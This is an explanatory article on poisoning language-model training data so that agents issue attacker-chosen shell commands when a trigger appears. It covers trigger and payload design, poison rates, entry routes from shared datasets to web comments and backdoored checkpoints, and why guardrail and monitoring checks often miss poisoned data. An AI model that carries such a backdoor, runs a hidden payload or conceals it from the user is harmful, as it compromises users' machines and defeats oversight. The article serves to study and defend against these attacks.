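# Poisoned training data that makes language models run malicious commands

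## How a training example becomes a command that runs

Language models learn to write shell commands, code and tool calls from examples, many of which come from people the developer doesn't know. In data poisoning, an attacker writes or alters some of these examples so that the trained model answers a harmless request with a harmful command when a condition the attacker chose is met. A chatbot only displays the command, so a person has to copy and run it. If a program automatically executes what the model writes, the command runs immediately on the user's machine.

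### From a pair in a dataset to a running command

The process starts with a prompt–action pair, a training example that joins a request to something a computer can execute. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical pair for Bash, the usual command language of Linux. The request is to list the files in a folder that were last opened over an hour ago, and the action is `find /workspace -type f -amin +60`. The paper's training set has 40,939 such pairs, merged from four public datasets and a scraped collection of example commands. Suppose a similar dataset pairs the request "list the unfinished notes in this project" with `grep -rl "TODO" .`, which prints the names of files containing the word TODO and changes nothing.

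A model reads this pair as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that really came next more probable. In symbols, training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

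where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. After enough updates on enough similar pairs, the search command becomes a likely continuation of the request. Note that nothing in the formula refers to whether the command is correct, whether it is safe, or who wrote it.

Developers apply this objective in stages. The first, pretraining, uses very large collections of text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained their models on 100 billion tokens from the web. A pretrained model can continue a document but does not yet reliably answer a request. Everything after pretraining is called post-training. It usually includes fine-tuning on a smaller, chosen set of examples, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program or another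 model scores the attempts. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, explains that when developers fine-tune on conversations, the loss by convention counts only the model's own turns. The notes request therefore serves as context, and training adjusts the weights only to predict the search command.

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many people train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, giving $W + BA$. $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension $r$ is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 8$, the adapter has 65,536 numbers to learn, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. That is enough to carry a new behaviour, and Syros and colleagues planted all their backdoors with LoRA.

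The model itself only produces text. An agent is a model running in a loop that acts on that text. The program that provides the model's tools and executes its calls is the harness. Claude Code and Codex are two commercial harnesses for programming work. When the user types the notes request, the harness assembles a context $c_k$ from its standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model maps that context to an action $a_k = f_\theta(c_k)$. Here the action is a tool call, a structured output that names a tool (the shell) and its arguments (the search command). The harness executes the call, appends the call and its result $o_k$ (the list of files) to the context, and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of another tool call.

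The harness checks that a call has the right form for the tool, and a well-formed deletion passes that check just as a well-formed search does. The harness also runs with privileges that, as Syros and colleagues note, are "often the same as the user's". In those cases, the model's calls can delete, upload or install anything the user can.

Suppose the dataset also contains altered copies of the pair, in which the context contains a marker somewhere, TRIGGER, and the recorded answer includes a further call, PAYLOAD, next to the ordinary search. The training procedure does not change. Syros and colleagues illustrate the outcome with nearly the same request, "Find leftover TODOs". One of the agent's tools returns text that contains the trigger, the model issues the payload call alongside the search, and the harness executes both. The final reply gives a correct list of notes and mentions only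 the search, so the user has no reason to look further.

### Backdoors and the numbers that describe them

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only under a condition chosen by the attacker. Syros and colleagues define one by its trigger, payload and poison rate. The trigger is a map $\tau$ that adds the condition to an input $x$. The payload is a map $\pi$ that rewrites the proper output $y$ into the attacker's command, which might delete the working files, leak what the user types or open the machine to remote control. The poison rate $\rho$ sets how many examples the attacker uses. The attacker takes a subset of size $\rho|D|$ from a clean dataset $D$ and adds the altered pairs $(\tau(x), \pi(y))$.

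Poison rates from different studies can't be compared directly because their denominators differ. Hu and colleagues count tokens of pretraining text, and their main rate is 0.1%. Syros and colleagues count poisoned recordings of agent tasks relative to clean ones, and their higher rate is 50%. They also add one clean counterfactual for each poisoned example (a copy without the trigger and payload, which teaches the model when not to produce the payload), so poisoned examples make up about a quarter of the final mixture. Hu and colleagues still use far more poisoned examples, since their 0.1% corresponds to roughly half a million documents. Syros and colleagues started from only about 2,400 solved tasks, so their 50% is on the order of a thousand examples.

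Two probabilities then describe how well the backdoor works. With $\theta^*$ for the weights after poisoning, the attack success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\big[f(\tau(x);\theta^*) = \pi(y)\big],$$

the share of triggered trials in which the payload appears, and the false-trigger rate is

$$\mathrm{FTR} = \Pr\big[f(x;\theta^*) = \pi(y)\big],$$

the share of trials without the trigger in which it appears anyway. An attacker wants the first near one and the second near zero, since a payload that fires at random soon gives the model away.

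Studies differ in whether they measure only how often the model produces the payload or also how often the payload runs, and the difference between the two rates can be large. Syros and colleagues report both. In one condition, their smaller model produced the payload 41.3% of the time, and the payload also ran and had its intended effect 32.7% of the time. Hu and colleagues write that the agent "executes" the payload command, but they count a success when the output contains it and don't measure whether it runs. They also had another model judge whether the commands would work as written. It accepted 98.5% of those produced with one kind of trigger and 93.7% with the other, so the gap is probably small in their case.

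Hu and colleagues' headline figures also use a measure called Pass@32. They ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one run contained the payload. They argue that a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and many users, and the attacker needs only one success. That describes the attacker's position fairly, but the number is easy to misread. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of 32 succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^{32}$, so a 1% chance per run becomes 27.5%. Their best Pass@32, 92.7%, is compatible with a single-run rate anywhere from about 8% to about 93%, depending on how evenly the successes are spread over the prompts. They report the single-run rates separately. Comparisons with the false-trigger rate need the same care. On trigger-free versions of their tasks, Hu and colleagues found the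 payload in at most 0.06% of single runs. Spread evenly, that would be about 1.9% on the Pass@32 scale, which is not quite zero but still well below the triggered figures.

### Other ways to get a bad command

Several other failures end with the same harmful command running on the same machine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), sorts attacks by what the attacker controls, and under its scheme data poisoning requires control of some of the training data. In prompt injection, the attacker instead puts instructions into something the model reads after training, when it is in use, such as a web page or, in the running example, one of the project's notes. The model then follows them as if they came from the user.

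The clearest way to distinguish a prompt injection from a backdoor trigger is to give the same context to a different model. An injected instruction states what to do, so it may work on any model that can read it. A trigger need not mean anything, and one of those that Hu and colleagues used is a run of rare punctuation marks. When they gave the triggered prompts to models pretrained without poison, those models never produced the payload. The two attacks can still be combined. Hu and colleagues also placed the rare marks inside a pasted log excerpt or ticket, as an attacker would place an injection, but the text contained only the trigger, and the model had already learned the command in training.

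Poisoning an agent's memory (the notes it keeps between sessions) or its retrieval store (a database from which the system fetches passages into the context) also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so deleting the bad entry removes the behaviour. NIST accordingly classifies poisoning a retrieval database as indirect prompt injection. But OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for language-model applications, also covers "embedding data", which is text converted into the numerical vectors that retrieval systems search. The same incident could therefore be called either indirect prompt injection or data poisoning.

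OWASP treats model files that execute code on loading as a risk beyond data poisoning. Some file formats for saved models, especially Python's pickle format, can contain instructions that the computer runs while opening the file. This is ordinary malware, which needs no request or trigger and runs before the model produces any output. A file format that stores only numbers prevents this, but it doesn't prevent a backdoor, because a backdoor is stored in the model's numerical weights.

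Honest mistakes are also common. Westenfelder and colleagues manually checked the 224 pairs of requests and Bash commands in an earlier test set and rejected 113. Of these, 11 were duplicates and 102 had a faulty request, command or test environment. The command itself was wrong in 67 pairs. A model trained on such pairs can do damage, and the training objective treats accidental and deliberate errors alike. But the effects of accidental errors are untargeted, whereas a poisoned example links a condition chosen by the attacker to a command chosen by the attacker. A high rate of accidental errors also makes deliberate ones harder to notice.

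### Two cases that strain the definition

Suppose the attacker inserts no odd string and simply pairs the notes request, in many wordings, with the search plus PAYLOAD. This attack has no trigger by the wording of NIST's glossary, which describes a backdoor pattern as something one applies to an input or inserts into it. The case looks more like what NIST calls targeted poisoning, which changes the output on a small number of chosen inputs. But the boundary between the two is not sharp, because NIST's own example of targeted poisoning in language models involves queries that contain a particular trigger word.

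Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, tested defences on agents whose triggers were ordinary parts of a request: ".txt" in file tasks, "update" in database tasks, and "sneaker" in a shopping task. In one defence, the agent reworded each request before acting on it, to try to remove the trigger. This was ineffective. Li and colleagues explain that somebody who wants sneakers has to say so, and rewording cannot drop the word without changing the request.

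It seems better, then, to define the trigger as a condition, meaning a set $C$ of inputs. A special string is the simplest way to specify such a set. The attack success rate is then the share of inputs in $C$ that produce the payload, and the false-trigger rate is the share of inputs outside $C$ that do. Under this definition, the poisoned notes request is a backdoor whose trigger is the request itself. The definition breaks down if $C$ contains every request, because no clean inputs remain and the false-trigger rate has no meaning. The model is then openly harmful, which anyone's first test would reveal. When the condition is the request itself, defenders also cannot compare the model's behavior on the same task with and without the trigger, because they cannot remove the trigger without also removing the task.

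The payload is the other difficult case. Many software projects tell users to install a program with one line that downloads a script from the project's address and runs it immediately. Hu and colleagues chose a payload that differs from such a line only in using the attacker's address, and some of their poisoned documents present it as a routine installation step. Checking what the address serves today doesn't help, because whoever controls it can replace the script at any time, even long after training.

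So the text of an example does not always decide whether it is poisoned. What decides is who wrote or altered it, and for what purpose. This has an awkward consequence. If an honest project lets its address lapse and a criminal buys it, every model that learned the honest line now recommends the criminal's script, although no training example was ever poisoned. The definition excludes that case, I think rightly

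, since nobody set out to change what the model does, but the user's machine is no safer for it.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that gives the subject its importance is that somebody who can only contribute data may end up running code on a stranger's machine. It rests on five premises:

1. The attacker's examples enter the data on which a developer trains a model.
2. The model learns the association between trigger and payload.
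3. The association carries over to requests that were not in the data, and it survives later training.
4. The trigger occurs while somebody is using the model.
5. The harness executes the payload.

All five steps must succeed for the attack to work. Entry, learning and survival need to succeed only once per model. The trigger and execution can succeed in any session with any user, so a low success rate at those two steps can be enough for an attacker who does not care which user is hit.

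No study here tests the whole chain. Hu and colleagues come closest for an attacker who can only contribute text. They assume the poisoned text gets into the training data, citing earlier work that found this practical, and then directly test whether the model learns the behavior and keeps it through later training. Their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, reached the 92.7% Pass@32 after all of its post-training on clean data, in a test whose trigger file paths did not appear in the poisoned documents. With the rare punctuation marks as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. Success rose with model size across the three sizes they trained, but commercial models are far larger, and it is unknown whether the trend continues to that size.

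Syros and colleagues tested real coding harnesses in sandboxes, and the payloads ran and had their intended effect in up to 96.2% of triggered trials. They assumed a stronger attacker, who controls the entire fine-tuning process and publishes the finished model for others to download, so their results don't show whether someone who only contributes data could get poisoned examples into another party's dataset. The results still bear on the last premise, because a harness handles a valid call the same way however the model came to produce it.

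The fourth premise has the least support. Hu and colleagues generated their test requests and file paths artificially, and Syros and colleagues placed the trigger in the test repositories. Their studies show what happens once a trigger is present, but they don't measure how often one would turn up in ordinary work. Whether the fifth premise holds depends on how people set up their agents. A sandbox or an approval prompt can stop a command after the model has produced it, and Syros and colleagues left out settings in which a person steps in between calls.

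## How poisoned examples enter training data

How easily an attacker's examples reach a developer's training data depends on what the attacker controls. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on fine-tuning by what the attacker can access: the data, the weights, adapters that other people will download, or a company's fine-tuning service, where a customer uploads data and sees only the resulting model's output. The survey mostly leaves out pretraining because the resources and defences involved are so different. The published results on planted commands, including those on pretraining, fit four kinds of attacker.

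| Attacker | Can change | Can see | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor to a shared dataset | Their own examples | The dataset's format and, if it is public, everyone else's examples | Other people's examples, the developer's filters, the training run |
| Someone who alters web pages or tools that a recorded agent uses | What the agent reads | Their own page or tool | How the agent responds, which recordings the developer keeps |
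| Someone who posts text that a web crawl collects | The wording of their posts | Public pages and, for open datasets, the published filters | What the crawler visits, what the filters keep, all later training |
| Publisher of a finished model or adapter | All of its training data and the weights themselves | Everything up to release | Who downloads it, how they train it further, what their harness permits |

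Results for one row don't carry over to the others, and Syros and colleagues' attacker belongs in the last.

### Contributors to a shared dataset

People who build training sets of commands often merge published sets, as Westenfelder and colleagues did. If an attacker gets examples into one of those sources, they end up in the merged set too, unless somebody removes them. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights or the training settings. But Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Malice in Agentland* that the attacker must know which calls the harness accepts, because recordings of invalid calls would at best teach the model to write calls that fail. That information is public for widely used agent frameworks.

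Boisvert and colleagues tested this route, which they call direct data poisoning, on two benchmarks. In τ-Bench the agent serves customers of a simulated shop by calling tools, and in WebArena it operates websites. The payload was a tool call that sends private information, such as a customer's details, to the attacker's server. An attack counted as successful if the agent made that call with the attacker's address.

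In the shop experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters was fine-tuned on 4,000 recordings of tasks that a large model had completed successfully, mixed with altered recordings in which the trigger appears next to an ordinary tool call and the call that leaks data follows immediately. Forty altered recordings had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of 1.02%, and 100 (2.5% of the clean set) gave 97.13%. A jump this steep probably shifts with the details of the training run, so 100 shouldn't be treated as a fixed threshold.

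Each example in the web data is a single step, recording what the agent saw on a page and what it did next. Boisvert and colleagues altered copies of existing steps and left the originals in the data, so each poisoned step had a clean counterpart. Adding 454 altered steps, about 1% of the 45,000 clean ones, gave the attack a success rate of 99.1%, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect.

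Larger models were no safer. With 200 altered shop recordings, the attack succeeded in 47% of tasks on a model with 3 billion parameters and in more than 99% on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The wording of the trigger mattered more than model size. In the web tests, at a 5% poison rate, a trigger in readable English had a 98.2% success rate, compared with 8.4% for a random-looking string of the same length.

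A contributor controls how many examples to submit but not how much clean data the developer adds to them, so it would help to know whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. These experiments don't show which, because the clean set stayed the same size and the number and share therefore rose together. Mixing the shop recordings with ten times as much clean data would weaken the attack only if the share matters.

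The poisoned models completed about as many tasks as models fine-tuned on clean data, so a developer who checks only performance would not notice the poisoning. Boisvert and colleagues also screened the training data with four guardrail models, which are trained to flag unsafe text or actions. GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught the most poisoned shop recordings, but flagged only 7.8% of them. It also flagged 51.8% of the clean ones, because ordinary shop conversations are full of addresses and card numbers. None of the four models flagged more than 7.5% of the poisoned web steps.

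Boisvert and colleagues put the altered recordings into the dataset themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether a maintainer would accept a hundred recordings from a stranger that show a shop's agent sending customer data to an outside address. The answer surely varies a lot between datasets.

### Altered pages and tools

Many developers now record a strong "teacher" model working through tasks on its own and fine-tune a smaller "student" model on the recordings, instead of paying people to demonstrate the tasks. An attacker can then poison the training data without direct access to the dataset.

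Suppose the teacher receives the notes request from the running example, in a project where the attacker has written an instruction into one of the files. The teacher follows the instruction and issues PAYLOAD alongside the search, and the harness records both calls. If the recording passes the developer's checks, the developer trains the student on an example that pairs the attacker's text with PAYLOAD. A prompt injection that would otherwise have affected one session then changes the weights of a model that many people may use.

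Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. In the shop version, the attacker controls one tool and hides the instruction in that tool's output, and 200 of the 4,000 recordings (5%) ended up poisoned. In the web version, the instruction is in the web pages, and 1,242 of about 54,000 steps (2.3%) ended up poisoned. The web recordings were also filtered. One model assigned each recording a goal, and another scored whether the recording made sense given that goal. Only recordings with high scores went into the training set.

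In the tests, the trigger was the injected instruction itself, so ordinary prompt injection could explain some of the obedience. To measure how much, Boisvert and colleagues tested the student model without the poisoned training. It obeyed the instruction in 17% of shop tasks and 41% of web tasks. After fine-tuning on the poisoned recordings, it obeyed in 100% and 91.65%, respectively. The training greatly worsened an existing weakness, so the attack falls somewhere between a prompt injection and a backdoor with a meaningless trigger.

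Some of the rise may have occurred because the student got better at carrying out instructions on web pages in general, including the attacker's. It completed only 0.6% of the web tasks before fine-tuning and about 16% afterwards. A student fine-tuned on clean recordings would be a fairer baseline.

Screening worked better here in one case, where the guardrail model AprielGuard flagged 69.3% of the poisoned web steps and none of the clean ones. More than 370 poisoned steps would remain, and Boisvert and colleagues note that this exceeds the 225 that had some effect in the direct-poisoning test. But 225 was the bare minimum and was measured with a different trigger, so it is unclear how well the attack would work after such a filter. On the shop data, the best guardrail detected 20.8% of the poisoned recordings, which would leave 158, and it wrongly flagged half of the clean data.

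The teacher model is probably the least reliable step in this route, because it must visit the altered page and then follow the instructions injected there. The experiment guaranteed the visit by design, and its web teacher was Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024. A teacher that better resists injected instructions would pass fewer of them on.

### Text that a web crawl collects

An attacker who posts text on the open web needs no access to a dataset or a teacher agent, but depends on other people's software to collect it. In the best-known early result, Carlini and colleagues (2024) exploited datasets that list web addresses and leave each user to download the content. If a domain lapses, whoever buys it controls what later users download from it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the resulting estimate that about $60 spent on lapsed domains would have been enough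 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. In a set of 400 million items, that is 40,000. The method doesn't work against datasets that store the content itself, as many text collections do.

Carlini and colleagues also targeted Wikipedia, which many developers train on. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, point out that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. They asked whether an attacker could reach the rest of the web through public comment sections. For a page drawn at random from a crawl, they estimate the chance that a planted comment reaches the final dataset as

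$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable}).$$

Here a page is injectable if the attacker can place a comment on it, and a comment is captured if it is still there after software has reduced the page to plain text. Graf and colleagues found comment systems on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl by Common Crawl, a public web archive. They didn't post on real sites, which could have harmed the people who run them. They swapped comments in stored copies of pages for their own text and ran the copies through the software used for Dolma 3. The conversion to plain text kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the pages with captured comments then passed the filters. The product is

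$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or 0.13%. The filters score whole pages, so a comment mostly shares the fate of the page around it.

Graf and colleagues stress that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067%, but the comparison is loose. The first percentage is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while the second is a share of the finished dataset. Reaching 0.13% would also take a comment on every crawled page that accepts them. The number of attempts is more informative. An attacker who wants $n$ documents in the dataset must try about $n/0.0013$ random pages. Graf and colleagues set $n$ to 250, the number of documents that Souly and colleagues (2025) found sufficient to plant a backdoor. That gives about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible for an attacker who automates the posting.

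The estimate of 190,000 pages doesn't establish how many an attacker would need to plant a command, because Souly and colleagues didn't plant commands. Hu and colleagues planted them using about half a million documents. At the same inclusion probability, getting that many documents into the training data would take attempts on nearly 400 million pages, though far fewer documents might be enough.

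The real probability could be lower or higher than 0.13%, because many sites block automated comments in ways that a stored page doesn't reveal, and other developers use different crawlers and filters. Graf and colleagues also tested advertisements, which failed because their text never appears in the plain text that developers train on. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. This removed nonsense strings and repeated instructions but left about two thirds of the planted opinions intact. It would probably also remove a trigger made of odd symbols.

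Poisoned text in the training data matters only if it changes the model. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing claims that one brand is better than its rival, then measured how often each model preferred the promoted brand. With 0.1% of training tokens poisoned, the largest model's preference for that brand rose by 19 percentage points, to 71.5%. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean conversations, 2.6 points of that increase remained. A slight preference for a car maker is very different from producing a shell command, so these results provide little evidence about whether poisoned comments could make a model do that.

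### Publishers of finished models and adapters

Someone who publishes a poisoned model chooses every training example, sets the poison rate, tests the result and releases the model when the attack works, so they don't have to evade anyone else's data filters. The attack then depends on other people downloading the model or an adapter, which people also share openly.

Choosing the clean examples matters as much as choosing the poisoned ones. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, demonstrates this with models that repair security flaws in code. When the code belongs to the Linux kernel, the models also insert one harmless line that prints a message. The trigger is the project itself, which the models detect from file paths and coding style. To keep the behaviour from spreading to other code, AISLE also trained the models on clean examples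 from other projects in the same programming language and from other operating-system kernels. A contributor could submit some clean examples too, but wouldn't control the rest of the training set.

A developer who downloads such a model may fine-tune it on clean data, and Boisvert and colleagues tested whether that removes the backdoor. They took models trained on heavily poisoned data (50% poisoned for the shop tasks, 25% for the web tasks) and trained them further on clean examples. For the shop tasks they used up to 5,000 clean examples, and for the web tasks they used a clean version of the same data they had poisoned. The attack still succeeded in more than 90% of shop tasks and in all web tasks.

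Boisvert and colleagues then tried to detect the backdoored models in use. Watch the Weights, which looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the model, flagged every task where the backdoor fired. It also flagged 97% of the harmless shop tasks and 100% of the harmless web tasks, which makes it useless as an alarm. Asking another model to judge each action gave inconsistent results. On the web tasks, GPT-5 mini caught every malicious call without a false alarm, while the larger GPT-5 caught 29%. On the shop tasks, GPT-5 mini caught none and raised false alarms on 89% of the harmless ones. The researchers' explanation is that sending data to an outside address is often legitimate, so a judge has to know the user's goal and what the agent has already done.

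A publisher can also plant a backdoor without any poisoned training data, by editing the model's weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons can backdoor a capable agent model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) adds that the technique, Lazarus, needs no retraining and uses neurons that are almost never active. In one example, a change of date could make the agent download and run the attacker's code. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, which a stolen account or a breach of the developer's storage could provide. An outsider with that access can therefore backdoor even a model that a company built itself and never released.

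In *Trained to betray*, a post about coding agents published on 12 November 2026, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues say that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can be used to achieve remote code execution. This means running an attacker's code on someone else's machine.

### Cases outside research

Deliberately bad data has reached training sets. Zhang and colleagues traced the output of three tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers. Two are tarpits, which serve crawlers an endless maze of generated pages to waste their time. The third, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate errors, and 66.5% of its code samples contained made-up facts, misused software interfaces or broken logic. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from these tools in Common Crawl and one tarpit page in FineWeb,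 a released pretraining dataset.

This confirms that text planted by outsiders can pass from a website into a dataset that people download for training. Unlike a planted command, this text has no trigger or chosen payload, so at worst a model that learned from enough of it would write worse code in general. A single page in FineWeb is very little, but the count covers only addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, so the true amount may be larger.

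Ordinary malware aimed at people who build agents is easier to find. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious releases of a Microsoft package for building agents. The releases contained code that steals passwords and access keys, which ran whenever Python started, whether or not anyone used the package. The package had more than 190,000 downloads a month.

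None of these works records an attack outside research in which poisoned examples made a deployed model produce the attacker's command. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus either. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there have been none. Someone whose agent ran a planted command might find one odd line in a log, and would reasonably suspect an ordinary mistake or a prompt injection before a poisoned example from the model's training months earlier.

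## How training ties a request to a command

The developer's own training run teaches the model the poisoned examples along with the rest of the data, because the loss doesn't depend on who wrote an example. When examples answer the same request in different ways, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions of those answers in the data. The model therefore learns to give a planted answer with a probability equal to its share of the answers to that request.

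### A worked example

Suppose $n$ training pairs contain the same request, and $k$ of them answer it with PAYLOAD. If the model gives PAYLOAD the probability $p$ and the ordinary command the probability $1-p$, these pairs contribute

$$L(p) = -k\log p - (n-k)\log(1-p)$$

to the loss. The model computes $p$ from a score $s$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and training moves the score in small steps against the slope

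$$\frac{dL}{ds} = (n-k)\,p - k\,(1-p).$$

Each poisoned pair therefore raises the score by $1-p$, and each clean pair lowers it by $p$. These changes cancel when $p = k/n$.

Suppose a dataset has 20,000 clean pairs, 400 of which answer the notes request from the running example with the search command. An attacker adds 40 pairs that answer the same request with PAYLOAD. In one version of the attack, the poisoned pairs look like the clean ones except for the command. In the other, all 40 also contain a particular phrase that appears in only 2 of the clean pairs.

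| Notes request | Clean pairs | Poisoned pairs | Best-fitting probability of PAYLOAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distinguishing phrase in the data | 400 | 40 | 40/440, about 9% |
| Phrase in the data and in the request | 2 | 40 | 40/42, about 95% |
| Phrase in the data but not in the request | 398 | 0 | 0% |

The attacker adds 0.2% to the dataset in both versions. The phrase reduces the number of clean pairs that compete with the poisoned ones in the same context. It also hides the attack, because the notes request never produces the payload without the phrase.

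A command usually consists of several tokens, which the model generates one at a time. The 9% or 95% applies to the first token where the poisoned answer differs from the clean one. If the payload is identical in all 40 pairs, every training example that reaches this token continues the same way, so each remaining token has a probability close to one. In this idealised picture, a long payload is almost as likely as a short one.

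### From a probability to an answer

Whether a payload appears depends on how the software running the model picks tokens from their probabilities. If it always picks the most likely token, a payload with a 9% probability never appears and one with a 95% probability always does. If it samples, drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities, the 9% payload appears in about one in eleven answers.

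Most software also has a temperature setting $T$, which replaces each probability with one proportional to $p^{1/T}$. Values below 1 make the likelier answer even more likely. At $T = 0.7$, the 9% falls to about 4% but the 95% rises to nearly 99%, so a low temperature suppresses only weak associations.

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of poisoned fine-tuning, suggests that always choosing the most likely token is a weak defence in practice. The researchers poisoned models so that a chosen year, place, animal or name would appear when the models wrote a poem from a title. Across three models, the planted words appeared in 38.4% of outputs when the models always chose the most likely token and in 38.9% when they sampled. If every title had a 38% chance of producing the planted word through a single choice, always choosing the most likely token would have produced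 none. The association was probably strong for some titles and weak for others, which an average success rate doesn't distinguish from a middling chance on every request.

### Repeated passes and unfamiliar requests

Developers often train on the same dataset several times, and each pass is called an epoch. Repetition doesn't change the best-fitting probability, since 80 out of 84 is the same proportion as 40 out of 42, but it brings the model closer to that probability. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of how much this matters. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction.

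In their main experiment, Wan and colleagues trained models to judge whether text is positive or negative, or toxic or harmless, using about 500 examples from each of ten datasets. They poisoned five of the datasets with hostile texts that mentioned James Bond but carried a favourable label. With 100 of these texts, about 2% of the training set, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond across 13 datasets it had not been trained on. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall.

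The 92.8% came after ten epochs. After two, the figure was only 21.4%, although the model's general accuracy was already within 4.5% of its final level. The model had learned the common patterns before the rare one. Wan and colleagues also saw this in the loss. After two epochs the poisoned examples still had unusually high losses, so discarding the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss removed half of the poisoned ones. After six epochs, removing half of them would have required discarding 53.2% of the data, because by then the model predicted the poisoned answers well.

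More passes over the training data can also move the model's probabilities away from an average like the 9% in the worked example. The 440 notes requests may all be worded differently, and a large model trained for long enough can memorise which wording goes with which answer. Its probability of PAYLOAD then approaches one for the 40 poisoned wordings and zero for the 400 clean ones. If a user words the request in a new way, the probability may be high or low, depending on which examples the model treats as similar.

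A neural network uses the same weights for every request, so it can answer a new wording that a table of frequencies would have no entry for. The shared weights also mean that an update for one request changes the output for others. This makes fine-tuning useful, but it also spreads a planted association to requests the attacker never wrote.

How far the association spreads depends on the variety of the poisoned examples. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues trained models on 756 tasks and tested them on 119 different ones. They always used 756 poisoned examples but spread them across 2 to 72 of the training tasks. When only two tasks contained poison, adding the trigger phrase to the test inputs lowered the model's scores by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. With 36 poisoned tasks, the drop was between 42.9 and 46.0 points. Poisoned examples from two tasks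 fit a rule limited to those tasks as well as they fit a rule that covers all tasks. As more tasks contain the phrase, it becomes harder to fit the examples with a limited rule.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar contrast on a task with short social media posts. The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time with 100 poisoned examples from an independent training set, which made up 1% of the training data. It succeeded less than 8% of the time with examples made by repeating or paraphrasing a smaller test set, even at a 2% poison rate. The paper suggests that the smaller set may have covered too narrow a range of content, but does not test that explanation separately.

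Models can also generalise the planted answer. In one version of the *PoisonForge* attack, the ten poisoned examples mentioned seven different years. The models then used 39 different years on average, 82% of which were not in the poisoned examples. The count includes any year that a text would have mentioned anyway. With personal names, the models mostly repeated the few they had seen. An attacker who plants a command usually wants no variation, since a command with a changed address would contact the wrong server.

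In Wan and colleagues' 756-task experiment, the poisoned examples were meant to teach the model to answer with the trigger phrase. Instead, the poisoned models usually broke down, and their outputs averaged two characters. This result would satisfy an attacker who wants errors, but it isn't evidence that poisoning can make a model write an exact command.

### The number of poisoned examples and their share

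Adding clean data affects the two versions of the worked example differently. Suppose the developer collects ten times as much clean data and the attacker adds nothing. Without the phrase, 4,000 clean pairs now compete with the 40 poisoned ones, and the payload's probability falls from 9% to 1%. With the phrase, the probability stays at 95% if the phrase doesn't occur in the new data. If it occurs at the old rate, there are 20 competing pairs and the probability falls to 67%. The amount of clean data should therefore matter very little for a trigger that nobody else writes.

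Experiments support this for behaviours that consist of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained larger models on more text, as is usual, and the largest got more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

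Souly and colleagues poisoned training data so that models would write gibberish after a trigger string. They measured success by how much less predictable the text became, so any sufficiently random text would have passed. In further pretraining runs, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. The success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data.

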